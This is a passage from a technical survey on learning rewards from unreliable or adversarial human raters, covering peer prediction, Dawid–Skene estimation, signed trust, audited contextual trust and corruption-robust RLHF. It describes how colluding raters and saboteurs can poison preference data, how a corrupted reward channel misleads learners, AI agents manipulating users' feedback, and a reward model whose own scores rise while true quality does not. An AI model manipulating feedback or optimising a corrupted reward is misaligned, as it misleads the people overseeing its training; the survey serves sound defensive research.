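Later versions make this kind of collusion less attractive. Qiu and colleagues have separate "experts" predict the peer's answer and score the experts on their accuracy. Once the experts know that everyone always says "dislike", they learn nothing from another "dislike", so that answer gets no reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If those beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large and diverse group. Their experiments used language models in place of human raters.

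*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a version that pays for the statistical information that a rater's answers share with a peer's over at least two tasks. Answering at random or always giving the same answer earns nothing. But Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, for a large class of methods that work without information about how raters' opinions are related, raters can't earn more by being honest than by agreeing to relabel their answers in certain ways, such as swapping "like" and "dislike". Colluders could earn more than honest raters by ignoring the food and answering "like" whenever the restaurant's name starts with a letter from A to M, because their answers would then match perfectly. The proofs exclude this by assuming that people base their answers only on their opinions.

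In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Raters earn higher scores for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. If 40% of raters choose pizza but the typical prediction was 25%, those who chose pizza earn a score of $\ln(0.40/0.25)=0.47$ for that answer.

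The developer doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are related, but the method requires many raters with similar starting beliefs. A group can exploit the method by having one account predict that almost nobody will give the group's answer. This makes the answer look surprisingly common, which raises the other members' pay. That account gets a very low score, but if the platform can't fine it, it loses only its fee.

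With any of these payments, a rater who cares about the decision will still lie if lying is worth more to them than the pay they lose. It's also unclear whether people respond to the incentives as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants told the truth more often for a fixed fee than for peer-prediction payments.

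## What can be proved about learning whom to trust

Golden questions and accuracy-based weights only work if the developer knows some of the right answers. Working out who is lying from the ratings alone, by looking at who agrees with whom, would save the expense of getting those answers. This is possible under certain assumptions, and several proofs show that it is impossible without them.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

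The standard method for learning which raters to trust comes from a 1979 paper by Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. They assume every question has one true answer, each rater makes errors at a fixed rate, and raters err independently of each other. The algorithm starts with roughly the majority answer to each question and counts how often each rater agrees with those answers. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

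A small example shows why agreement reveals reliability. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Let $c_i=2p_i-1$, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$2\,P(i\text{ and }j\text{ agree})-1=c_i\,c_j.$$

Say Ann and Raj agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Ben on 26%, and Raj and Ben on 32%. The three products are then 0.48, −0.48 and −0.36, which gives

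$$c_{\text{Ann}}^2=\frac{0.48\times(-0.48)}{-0.36}=0.64.$$

So $c_{\text{Ann}}$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it's 0.8, Ann is right 90% of the time, Raj 80% and Ben 20%. If it's −0.8, Ann is right 10% of the time, Raj 20% and Ben 80%. The learner has narrowed the possibilities to these two without looking up any answers, but it doesn't know which side is telling the truth. More questions won't help, because both possibilities fit the agreement rates perfectly.

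The result is worse if the errors aren't independent. Suppose Ben controls two accounts that always give the same random answer, so that each agrees with Ann half the time. The only solutions to the equations treat Ann's answers as random and Ben's two accounts as either both always right or both always wrong.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows adversaries to violate the Dawid–Skene model in any way. If questions have $K$ possible answers, its approach needs more than $K^2$ honest raters, so for yes-or-no questions, five honest raters out of 100 could in principle be enough, rather than a majority. However, the approach depends on the adversaries violating the model, and saboteurs who each judge independently and then report the opposite fit it perfectly.

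### Why reversing everyone fits equally well

Comparisons have the same problem. If rater $k$ has reliability $\beta_k$, the chance that they prefer $x$ to $y$ depends only on the product

$$\beta_k\,\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr).$$

Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta$ leaves all these products unchanged. The learner therefore cannot tell from the data whether three honest colleagues want cheap lunches and one saboteur contradicts them, or one honest colleague wants healthy lunches and three saboteurs contradict her. If it picks the wrong explanation, it will order the lunches people like least.

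Hosseini and colleagues prove that the sign is the only ambiguity that matters. If the comparisons link all the options together, and the raters overlap on enough pairs of options with different rewards, then unlimited data determines the rewards up to an added constant, a scale and a sign. The constant doesn't affect any comparison, and the designer can fix the scale by setting the largest trust value to 1.

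To choose the sign, they assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. Their method starts with all rewards at zero and the same positive trust in everybody, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that the larger side wins. Later updates then reduce or reverse the trust in raters who disagree. If the saboteurs are in the majority, the same procedure picks the wrong version. (The next section reports how this works in simulations.)

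When raters differ in consistency, an honest majority may not be enough for the better option to get most of the votes. Suppose two honest but hesitant raters each pick the better lunch 65% of the time, and one determined saboteur picks it 12% of the time. The better lunch then gets only 47% of the votes on average.

The need for an outside assumption is very general. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study a learner that sees a numerical reward in each situation, or *state*, and knows that something may have altered the number. For any true reward $R$ between 0 and 1, there's another possible world where the true reward is $1-R$ but corruption makes the learner see the same numbers. They prove that if the learner can't rule out any reward or any kind of corruption, every strategy has a worst-case loss at least half that of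 the worst strategy.

Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, gives a similar result for a person whose feedback somebody else controls. If the manipulator can make the person send any message, and has no preference about which victim sends which message, then the messages carry no information about what the person wants. Ward adds that this holds even if the learner is only unsure whether manipulation is happening. That seems too strong for a learner that can assign a probability to manipulation. In the earlier calculation, a report of B still gave odds of 4 to 1 despite a 20% chance that it came from a liar who always says B.

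Ward discusses one outside assumption, the *shared value prior*, under which all humans have similar rewards. He proposed it to give AI agents less reason to manipulate other agents' users, but it would also let a learner compare a suspicious source with everyone else. Rohin Shah commented on the post that he was wary of building in an assumption that may be false, and Ward agreed that this one may be false.

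A learner can also intervene instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are honest but misperceive their own experiences. Suppose a colleague is choosing between caterers whose lunches are good 80% and 40% of the time, but she notices only half of the good ones. She behaves exactly like an attentive colleague whose caterers serve good lunches 40% and 20% of the time, so nobody who sees only her choices can tell the two apart. If the bias is confirmation bias, however, the learner can test for it by arranging a run of bad lunches from one caterer. An unbiased person stops ordering from that caterer, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps ordering. This test fails for the colleague who misses half the good lunches. A strategic liar could also defeat it by switching caterers whenever an unbiased person would.

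### Honest on easy questions, biased on important ones

Dawid and Skene's method and the simplest version of signed trust both give each rater a fixed reliability. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, argue that real evaluators are often truthful about easy matters and biased about important ones. Ben may report honestly on whether lunch arrived on time and lie only about whether people liked the salad. The learner then can't use his good record on delivery times to judge his reports about the salad.

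In their model, the assistant sees a context $x$ in each round (such as the weather and the budget), chooses an action $a$, and receives a score from each of several evaluators. Evaluator $m$ reports

$$y_m=R^*(x,a)+\beta_m(x,a)+\text{noise},$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward and $\beta_m$ is here the evaluator's bias, which can differ from one context to the next. The assistant's *regret* is the true reward it loses by not always choosing the best action.

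Their main theorem is a lower bound. Suppose contested contexts make up a share $\mu$ of all rounds, fewer than half of the evaluators are honest there, and the right action is better than the wrong one by $\Delta$. The theorem says that after $T$ rounds, any learner that relies on the evaluators alone can have a regret of at least

$$\tfrac14\,\Delta\,\mu\,T.$$

If a tenth of lunches are contested and the gap is 0.4, the total is 100 units after 10,000 lunches, and it keeps growing at the same rate. Medians and other robust averages can't prevent this.

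The proof needs two worlds that produce identical reports but have different best actions. The two worlds in the printed proof don't seem to produce identical reports. A choice of lunch shows the problem. Suppose pizza is better in one world and salad in the other, honest evaluators report the truth, and corrupt evaluators praise salad in both. The evaluators disagree when pizza is better, but they all praise salad when salad is better. The learner can therefore tell the worlds apart by checking for disagreement, even if it has no idea who is honest.

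Ghasemi and Crowley's introduction describes a construction that does work, in which the honest and corrupt groups swap roles between two worlds. In both worlds, 20% of evaluators praise pizza and 80% praise salad. In one, pizza is better and the 80% are corrupt, while in the other, salad is better and the 20% are corrupt. Since the reports are identical, the learner orders pizza in the same share $q$ of contested rounds either way. It loses $(1-q)\Delta$ per contested round if pizza is better and $q\Delta$ if salad is better, so in at least one world it loses at least $\Delta/2$, which is twice the printed bound.

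This version works only if the learner doesn't know whether honest or dishonest evaluators are the majority. If it knew that 20% of evaluators were honest, it could trust the minority. The theorem as stated requires the honest share to be below one half in both worlds, so swapping a group of 20% with a group of 80% doesn't prove it, because the honest share would be 80% in one of them.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that when fewer than half of the raters are honest, the liars can copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled. In the lunch case, 20% of evaluators could praise pizza, 20% could praise salad, and the other 60% could give both the same score. Either of the smaller groups could be the honest one. Each makes up 20% of the evaluators, so a learner can't tell which is honest even if it knows the honest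 share.

### What a few audits can settle

Steinhardt and colleagues break the tie by having the manager rate a few items personally. Their method relies on honest raters roughly agreeing about which items are best. If a share $\alpha$ of raters is honest, they form a cluster of that size, and at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can be that large. With 20% honest raters, the manager has at most five candidates to compare with the personal ratings. Finding the clusters is hard because two raters rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern that many raters share.

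To find the best $\beta$ share of items (here $\beta$ isn't trust) with an average quality within $\epsilon$ of the true best, it is enough, up to constants, to have

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per rater}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{ratings by the manager}.$$

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the manager does not grow with the size of the crowd, as long as there are about as many items as raters. If the honest share of raters halves, each rater must provide eight times as many ratings, but the manager hardly any more. The algorithm gives every rater the same number of top places, because otherwise a spammer who praised half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who praised a tenth.

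"Honest" here means roughly agreeing with the manager. An audit like this can't show whether the manager knows what the staff want. If the manager is Dana, who thinks everyone should eat better, the algorithm will select the raters who share her bias.

Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses audits to learn *when* to trust each evaluator. In each round, the assistant

1. predicts how far to trust each evaluator in the current context, on a scale from 0 to 1;
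2. chooses the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that it also tries actions it knows little about;
3. collects the evaluators' scores;
4. with a small probability $p$, audits the action to find out whether it was really good, and updates its trust in each evaluator according to who was right;
5. updates its reward estimates, giving each score a weight equal to the predicted trust.

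Only audits change the trust predictions, which stops the assistant from learning to trust whoever agrees with the majority. With a suitable constant and logarithmic factors left out, Ghasemi and Crowley bound the regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}}+d\sqrt T+\epsilon T.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features that describe a context, and $d_{VC}$ measures how complicated the boundary is between contexts where an evaluator is honest and contexts where they aren't. More elaborate patterns of lying therefore take more audits to learn. Quadrupling the number of audits halves the first term. The last term covers biases smaller than a tolerance $\epsilon$, which the algorithm isn't designed to remove.

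There are two reasons to treat this guarantee with care. The proof counts a round in which the assistant wrongly trusts a liar as a loss of at most 1, but it doesn't seem to account for the false score staying in the assistant's later estimates. It also assumes that an audit is more likely than not to classify each evaluator correctly. This can fail for an evaluator who praises everything, because as the assistant improves, most of the actions it audits are good, and the evaluator passes nearly every audit. Occasionally auditing a randomly chosen action would help.

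They tested the algorithm in a simulation with ten evaluators, five actions and 20 features. Two evaluators were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and inverted the reward in the other half, and five gave every action a score of about 1. The algorithm's total regret levelled off near 100. Regret kept growing for a standard learner that averaged the scores, and grew even faster for one that used the median. The algorithm improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, but hardly improved beyond that. At audit rates below about 1%, it failed to learn whom to trust.

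Ghasemi and Crowley describe this as 80% adversarial, but the five flatterers don't favour any action over another. In the contexts where the three part-time liars are truthful, the average score still ranks the actions correctly. In the other contexts it narrowly reverses the ranking, because three inverted scores outweigh two honest ones. The median does badly because half of the scores are near 1 whatever the action. A learner that ignores the evaluators and uses only the audits is an important comparison, since a 5% audit rate gives it 250 reliable answers in 5,000 rounds. Ghasemi and Crowley include such a learner in their design but don't give its regret in their discussion of the results. The simulation also assumes that nobody tampers with the audits.

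Random audits can be wasteful. If the assistant audits 5% of rounds at random and evaluators disagree in a tenth of rounds, it gets one useful audit every 200 rounds on average. It would learn faster if it mostly audited questions on which evaluators disagree, though it would still need some random audits in case they all tell the same lie.

### Trusting a liar and distrusting an honest source

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove a lemma about the two mistakes a learner can make. If it trusts a liar, its estimates converge to the wrong value, and more data doesn't correct them. Distrusting an honest source only slows convergence to the right value. When the learner keeps a share $\rho$ of the honest data, its regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\rho}$, so discarding three quarters of that data only doubles this bound.

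Suppose ten people rate deliveries from the same caterer, with a random error of about one star per rating, and two of them also add a full star on purpose. One assistant trusts everyone, while another distrusts the two liars and four of the eight honest raters. The table gives the mean squared error of each assistant's average rating.

| Ratings per person | Trusts all ten | Trusts only four honest raters |
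|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.003 |

The suspicious assistant is already slightly ahead after four ratings per person. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a learner should set a high threshold for trusting people.

However, the lemma assumes that all honest evaluators report the same underlying reward, so any of them can replace any other. Suppose the day shift makes up 70% of the staff and honestly gives the caterer 3 stars, while the night shift honestly gives it 5. The true average is 3.6. An assistant that distrusts the night shift for disagreeing with the majority will settle on 3.0, and more ratings from the day shift won't change that. Here, distrusting honest people leaves a permanent bias, just as trusting liars does.

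The same thing can happen with questions. If only one colleague ever rates the gluten-free lunches, an assistant that stops listening to her has no data on them. The lemma's formula doesn't show this because $\rho$ is a single figure for all the data. The assistant may keep 95% of its ratings overall but none for the gluten-free lunches, and the bound for those lunches is then infinite. Trust that varies by context makes this more likely, because the assistant can stop listening to someone on the one subject that nobody else covers. Fleisig and colleagues tested filters that often removed honest dissenters, which suggests that the danger is real. Distrust is therefore fairly safe when other trusted people cover the same questions and share the same interests. Otherwise the assistant should check the source before discarding its reports.

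### When only a small share of the data is false

A developer who is willing to assume that most of the data is honest can get guarantees without audits. If a share $f$ of raters are one-sided liars, as in the earlier calculation, the largest reward gap they can reverse under the Bradley–Terry model is

$$-\ln(1-2f).$$

This is 0.02 when 1% of raters lie, 0.22 at 10% and 1.61 at 40%, and it becomes infinite at 50%. So if only a few raters lie, the assistant loses little on each question they reverse, because a close vote means that the two options are nearly equally good. (If the honest raters split evenly because they have strong and opposite preferences, a close vote can conceal much larger losses.)

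Liars do more harm if they can concentrate on one topic. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons are false, those 100 hardly matter when spread evenly across topics. But if only 150 comparisons involve vegan food and all 100 false ones are among them, the liars can decide what the assistant learns about it. Theoretical guarantees therefore depend on how thoroughly the data covers each kind of choice.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect all the comparisons and then change up to a share $\epsilon$ of them in any way. The learner fits a reward model, sets aside the share $\epsilon$ of comparisons that fit it worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. If the data covers every kind of difference between options well, the learner then optimises this reward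 using a method that tolerates corruption. If coverage is weaker, it keeps a range of plausible rewards and looks for the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one.

Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the loss of reward is at most of the following order:

| What the data has to cover | Order of the loss | If 1% is false | If 0.01% is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of difference between options | $\epsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
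| What the best behaviour does, by one measure | $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| What the best behaviour does, by another measure | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

To halve the bound in the last row, the developer would have to remove fifteen sixteenths of the false data. The weak bound may be partly a limitation of the method, since Mandal and colleagues attribute it to how little information their algorithm gets from one of its components. They also assume that the rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the learner knows $\epsilon$. If the developer sets $\epsilon$ too high, the learner discards honest comparisons, starting with the most unusual ones, so a minority like the night shift could lose its influence.

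More recent papers improve the guarantees for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) bounded the loss when labels flip at random with a known probability, and their bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves this to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data instead of sixteen. *SquareχPO* (2025) achieves the same rate without requiring rewards to be weighted sums of features, and the data only has to cover the behaviour the learner is compared with. These faster rates apply to random flips, not to coordinated lies.

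Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt sources instead of the share of false data. Suppose an assistant can send staff to any of 50 canteens, each canteen reports only its own rating, and at most two of the reports are false. Even if the assistant is a Bayesian learner that knows this limit and aims for the true reward, it can lose 98% of the best possible reward. After seeing all 50 ratings, it settles on a favourite, but the same ratings are also consistent with that canteen being the worst and another being the best.

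If each canteen rates only itself, no other rating can contradict a lie. If the canteens also rate each other, a majority vote gives the right answer as long as more than $2q$ of them rate each canteen, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. With two corrupt canteens, five ratings are enough, because at least three are true. One rating from a canteen that the assistant knows to be safe is also enough. Both results require the uncorrupted ratings to be exactly right, so they apply better to faulty sensors than to people with different tastes.

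When a learner can't get several views of the same thing, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of always taking the best-looking one. Suppose 100 lunches have excellent reviews, but the top-rated one has fake reviews. An assistant that always picks the top-rated lunch orders the fake one every day, while one that picks at random from the 100 orders it about once in 100 days. This works only if good options far outnumber fakes, and a supplier who knows the rule could undermine it by listing the same bad lunch under 100 names.

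## Simulations in which some of the raters lie

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true goal, programs some raters to be honest and others to lie, and compares the goal the learner infers with the true one. This measures the damage directly, which is impossible with real raters, because nobody knows their true preferences. The drawback is that the programmed liars follow a fixed rule, don't react to how much the learner trusts them, and often lie in exactly the way the learner's model allows for.

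### A trust value that can turn negative

As the last section described, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a learner can't tell from comparisons alone whether the rewards it has inferred are correct or reversed. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, tries to choose the correct version. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward that it infers from comparisons.) TriTrust-PBRL gives each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$, which can be positive, near zero or negative, and learns these values together with the rewards.

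Suppose rater $k$ compares two options, and $\Delta R$ is the learner's current estimate of how much better the first one is. The learner expects the rater to pick the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)$. Once it sees the answer, it changes $\alpha_k$ in proportion to

$$\bigl(y-\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)\bigr)\,\Delta R,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater picked the first option and 0 otherwise.

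Suppose the lunch assistant estimates that pizza is worth 2 more than salad, and its trust in a rater is 0.5. It predicts a 73% chance that she will pick pizza. If she does, the expression is 0.54 and trust in her rises. If she picks salad, the expression is −1.46 and trust in her falls. For someone who clicks at random, the expression averages −0.46, so trust in them drifts down until it reaches zero, where the rises and falls cancel. Trust in a saboteur who usually picks the worse option keeps falling below zero, and the assistant then counts each of his picks as evidence for the other option.

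Each of these updates depends on $\Delta R$, the learner's own estimate, so the learner judges raters by whether they agree with that estimate. If the estimate is reversed, the learner trusts honest raters less and saboteurs more, which pushes the estimate further in the wrong direction.

This makes the start of training important. Hosseini and colleagues set all rewards to zero at first, so the first update follows the larger group of raters. The trust values hardly change at this stage, because $\Delta R$ is still close to zero. The learner then judges all the raters against that early result.

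### How the starting point decides whom the learner believes

Hosseini and colleagues simulated four raters who each compared 256 pairs of options. No two raters saw the same pair, so the learner couldn't check one rater's answer against another's. They ran each mixture of raters 200 times with different random numbers, and counted a run as correct if the correlation between the inferred and true rewards was above 0.5.

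| Raters | Correct from a zero start | Correct from a large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 clicking at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 saboteur | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 saboteurs | 0% | 62.5% |

When the learner started from zero, it always sided with the majority, even when most raters were saboteurs. The large random start did better in the last row only because it often made the learner side against the majority.

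Hosseini and colleagues attribute the random start's failures to the learner trusting whichever raters happen to agree with its initial guess. But that alone should give about 50% in every row, and their settings suggest another cause. A large random start gives the learner strong initial opinions that almost nobody's answers support, so everyone looks unreliable. Trust starts at only 0.01, and with the published learning rates the first update would lower it to about −0.03 for a typical rater, whether or not the rater is honest. The method then rescales the trust values so that the largest has size 1, which turns this slight distrust into almost complete reversal. The learner would read everyone's answers backwards and learn the opposite of what the majority wants. This would explain why the random start scored below 50% with an honest majority and above 50% with a majority of saboteurs.

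Smaller random starts did little harm. When the typical initial gap between two options was 0.5 or less, roughly what an ordinary neural network begins with, the learner got the right answer in at least 92% of runs for every mixture with more honest raters than saboteurs. At a typical gap of 6, the learner never got the right answer from three honest raters and one random clicker.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten honest, random and sabotaging raters, with 100 runs of each. From a zero start, the learner was right in about 99% of runs when honest raters outnumbered saboteurs, about half the time when the two groups were equal, and almost never when saboteurs outnumbered honest raters. Random raters hardly affected this threshold, though many of them made it less sharp when the other two groups were nearly equal. The method can therefore work even when honest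 raters are a minority of all raters, as long as they outnumber the saboteurs.

### Liars who are sometimes honest

A saboteur who always inverts his answers is the easiest liar to use, because the learner can reverse them. In another test, Hosseini and colleagues replaced him with a rater who lied on a random quarter or half of the questions. From a zero start, the learner still inferred the right rewards in every run, because the other three raters were honest. But it didn't reverse the occasional liar's answers. Its trust settled near zero for the rater who lied half the time and slightly above zero for the one who lied a quarter of the time.

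A single trust value can do no better than this, because if somebody lies on a random half of the questions, their answers carry no information unless the learner can tell which half. It works less well against someone who chooses when to lie. If Ben lies only about salads, as in the last section, the learner's trust in him stays positive, so it counts those lies as weak evidence in the direction he wants. Hosseini and colleagues leave question-dependent trust to future work.

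Other methods also cope with fixed liars. Shejole and colleagues alternate between estimating rewards and estimating each rater's reliability, as Dawid and Skene did, and report that their method is robust to spammers and adversaries.

### From wrong rewards to wrong behaviour

Hosseini and colleagues then tested whether better rewards led to better behaviour. Simulated robots learned to perform tasks from the comparisons of four raters, one of whom was a saboteur. The team tested their method against three existing ones. PEBBLE gives all raters equal weight, RIME tries to filter out comparisons that look wrong, and MCP mixes comparisons to dilute false ones. They averaged the results over ten runs.

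In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target. It succeeded 100% of the time when trained on the true reward and about 85% of the time with TriTrust-PBRL. RIME reached about half that rate, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 points and the best competing method scored 570. TriTrust-PBRL also did much better than PEBBLE at opening a door. When a rater who clicked at random replaced the saboteur, all the methods could learn the sweeping task and the differences between them were smaller.

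PEBBLE's failure at sweeping is surprising, because one saboteur among four raters can't reverse the average vote on any pair; he only halves the honest raters' lead, for example from 80–20 to 65–35. But the robot learns while the raters are still answering. An error in the inferred reward changes what the robot does, and therefore which attempts the raters compare next. If the robot rarely succeeds to begin with, it may seldom produce the successful attempts that would correct the error.

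The comparison favours TriTrust-PBRL in two ways. The other methods look for suspicious answers without using the raters' identities, so they can't learn that one person always lies. The simulated saboteur also answers according to the formula TriTrust-PBRL assumes, with trust set to −1. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP weren't designed for this kind of liar.

A saboteur's consistency can even make him more useful than a random clicker. In a walking task with five raters, Hosseini and colleagues compared mixtures that differed in only one rater, who was either a saboteur or a random clicker. With two honest raters, two random clickers and a saboteur, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. When a third random clicker replaced the saboteur, it scored 263. The saboteur was more useful in three of the four pairs of mixtures, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000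 comparisons. More comparisons didn't help in the same way when saboteurs dominated.

The alternative model of trust from an earlier section gives each rater a fixed chance of reporting the opposite choice. In the simulations, it learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850 points, compared with 950 for signed trust. Since the simulated raters all followed the signed-trust formula, this test can't show which model fits real people better.

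### Assuming the wrong level of trust

Most learners don't estimate trust. The usual practice is to fix it at 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much harm a wrong value does.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated honest people who made random errors, at a rate the researchers controlled, as they moved around a small grid whose coloured squares were worth different amounts. The learner used five pieces of feedback to update its probabilities for 1,000 possible reward functions. One version used a fixed trust of 1, another estimated the trust beforehand, and a third was given the true value. When people made many errors, the fixed version did much worse than the other two. When people were more reliable than a trust of 1 implies, it did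 only a little worse. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate trust accurately to err on the low side.

They give three reasons for this asymmetry:

1. If people never make mistakes, the true goal remains a best explanation of their choices at any level of trust.
2. The more a learner trusts people, the more confident it becomes in whatever their choices suggest.
3. If somebody picks a worse option, the probability that the learner gives to this choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as trust rises.

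The lunch case illustrates the third reason. Suppose someone who wants cheap food picks a salad that is worth 2 less to them than the pizza, either by mistake or as a deliberate lie. In both cases, the assistant gives this choice a probability of 27% under the true goal if trust is 0.5, 12% if it is 1 and 0.2% if it is 3.

The first reason doesn't hold in general. At any finite level of trust, a choice is more likely under a goal that makes the chosen option much better than under a true goal that makes it only slightly better. It does hold in the lunch case, where the gap between the options is the same size under both goals.

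*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, since it states that the standard noisy-choice model is robust to any error in the assumed trust. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more precisely that the learner still ranks possible behaviours in the right order. The results differ because the learners have different amounts of feedback. Suppose a learner knows that someone picks the salad exactly 88% of the time. If it assumes a trust of 1, it infers a gap of 2, and if it assumes 3, it infers a gap of 0.67, but it ranks the salad higher in both cases. The learner in the grid had only five pieces of feedback, so excess trust made it too confident in a few mistakes.

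The theorem covers only positive trust values, so that robustness doesn't extend to saboteurs, whose real value is negative. A learner that assumes a positive value for a saboteur ranks the goals backwards, however much data it has. The theorem also assumes one person or one kind of signal. If a learner combines several, too much trust in one can change which goal ranks first, as the earlier calculations showed.

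### Estimating trust in advance

Ghosal and colleagues estimated how much to trust people by telling them which goal to pursue and observing how well their feedback matched it. The *Survey* explains that an exercise like this is necessary because choices alone don't separate how reliable a person is from how much they care. The exercise works for honest people who make mistakes, but a liar can follow the instructions perfectly and start lying afterwards, and the learner will then trust him more than anyone else.

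Estimating trust also helped with some systematic biases, improving the goals inferred from simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no single trust value described their behaviour across different goals. In many cases, a learner that knew the exact bias did far better than one that estimated trust. Estimating trust would also fall short with a liar who always favours one side, because a lower level of trust doesn't account for the direction of his errors.

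A study with seven real people gave similar results. Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip, while comparisons stayed easy. Estimating trust helped with demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it learned to ask for comparisons instead of poor demonstrations.

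Another approach is to assume that everyone sometimes answers at random. The *Survey* reports that Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, with a 10% chance of a random answer. Under that assumption, no answer has a probability below 5% or above 95%, so one lie can't shift the log-odds between two goals by more than $\ln 19\approx2.94$.

More recent work sets trust separately for each answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias explains a rater's choice. If it estimates a probability $D$, the learner's trust in that choice is

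$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the probability at which trust falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta=0.5$ and $k=10$, for example, trust is 0.95 if $D$ is 0.2 and 0.05 if $D$ is 0.8. Because the estimate concerns the choice and not just the question, a rater who gives a good answer to a misleading question keeps their influence.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that tend to trigger biases, using simulated labels, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer. They report that the trained model chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than a model trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The test is demanding because reducing trust in all the labels equally would leave the biased answers ahead. When a question has three false labels for every true one, the learner must trust each true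 label more than three times as much as each false one for the right answer to win.

The method needs some reliable data. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples per type of bias to correct the language model's consistent errors, and chose $k$ and $\theta$ using questions with known answers. Their questions also have answers that a language model can work out, whereas nothing in the text of Ben's rating shows whether he really disliked the salad.

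### Random false labels in language-model training

Experiments on language models usually start with a real set of comparisons and change some of the labels. The researchers don't know every rater's true preferences, but they can compare a model trained on the altered labels with one trained on the originals.

Replacing some of the training labels at random lowers a reward model's test scores surprisingly little. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on the original labels was right 84.3% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced at random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also stayed high, between 80.8% and 84.6%, when the labels were shifted systematically.

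Studies describe the share of false labels in different ways, so their percentages are easy to misread. When there are only two possible answers, a random label is right half the time, so replacing 50% of labels with random ones makes only about 25% of all labels false. Switching a random 50% to the other answer makes half of all labels false, and the labels then carry no information about which answer is right.

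*Aligning to Illusions* swapped labels, which shrank the average reward gap more than it hurt accuracy, as an earlier section described. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, even though its ranking of the two answers reversed on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell so little because many of these reversals cancelled out, with some right rankings becoming wrong and some wrong ones becoming right.

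The same paper used the reward models to choose answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels scored that pick. The picks of the model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than random ones. But that model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would think the system was improving.

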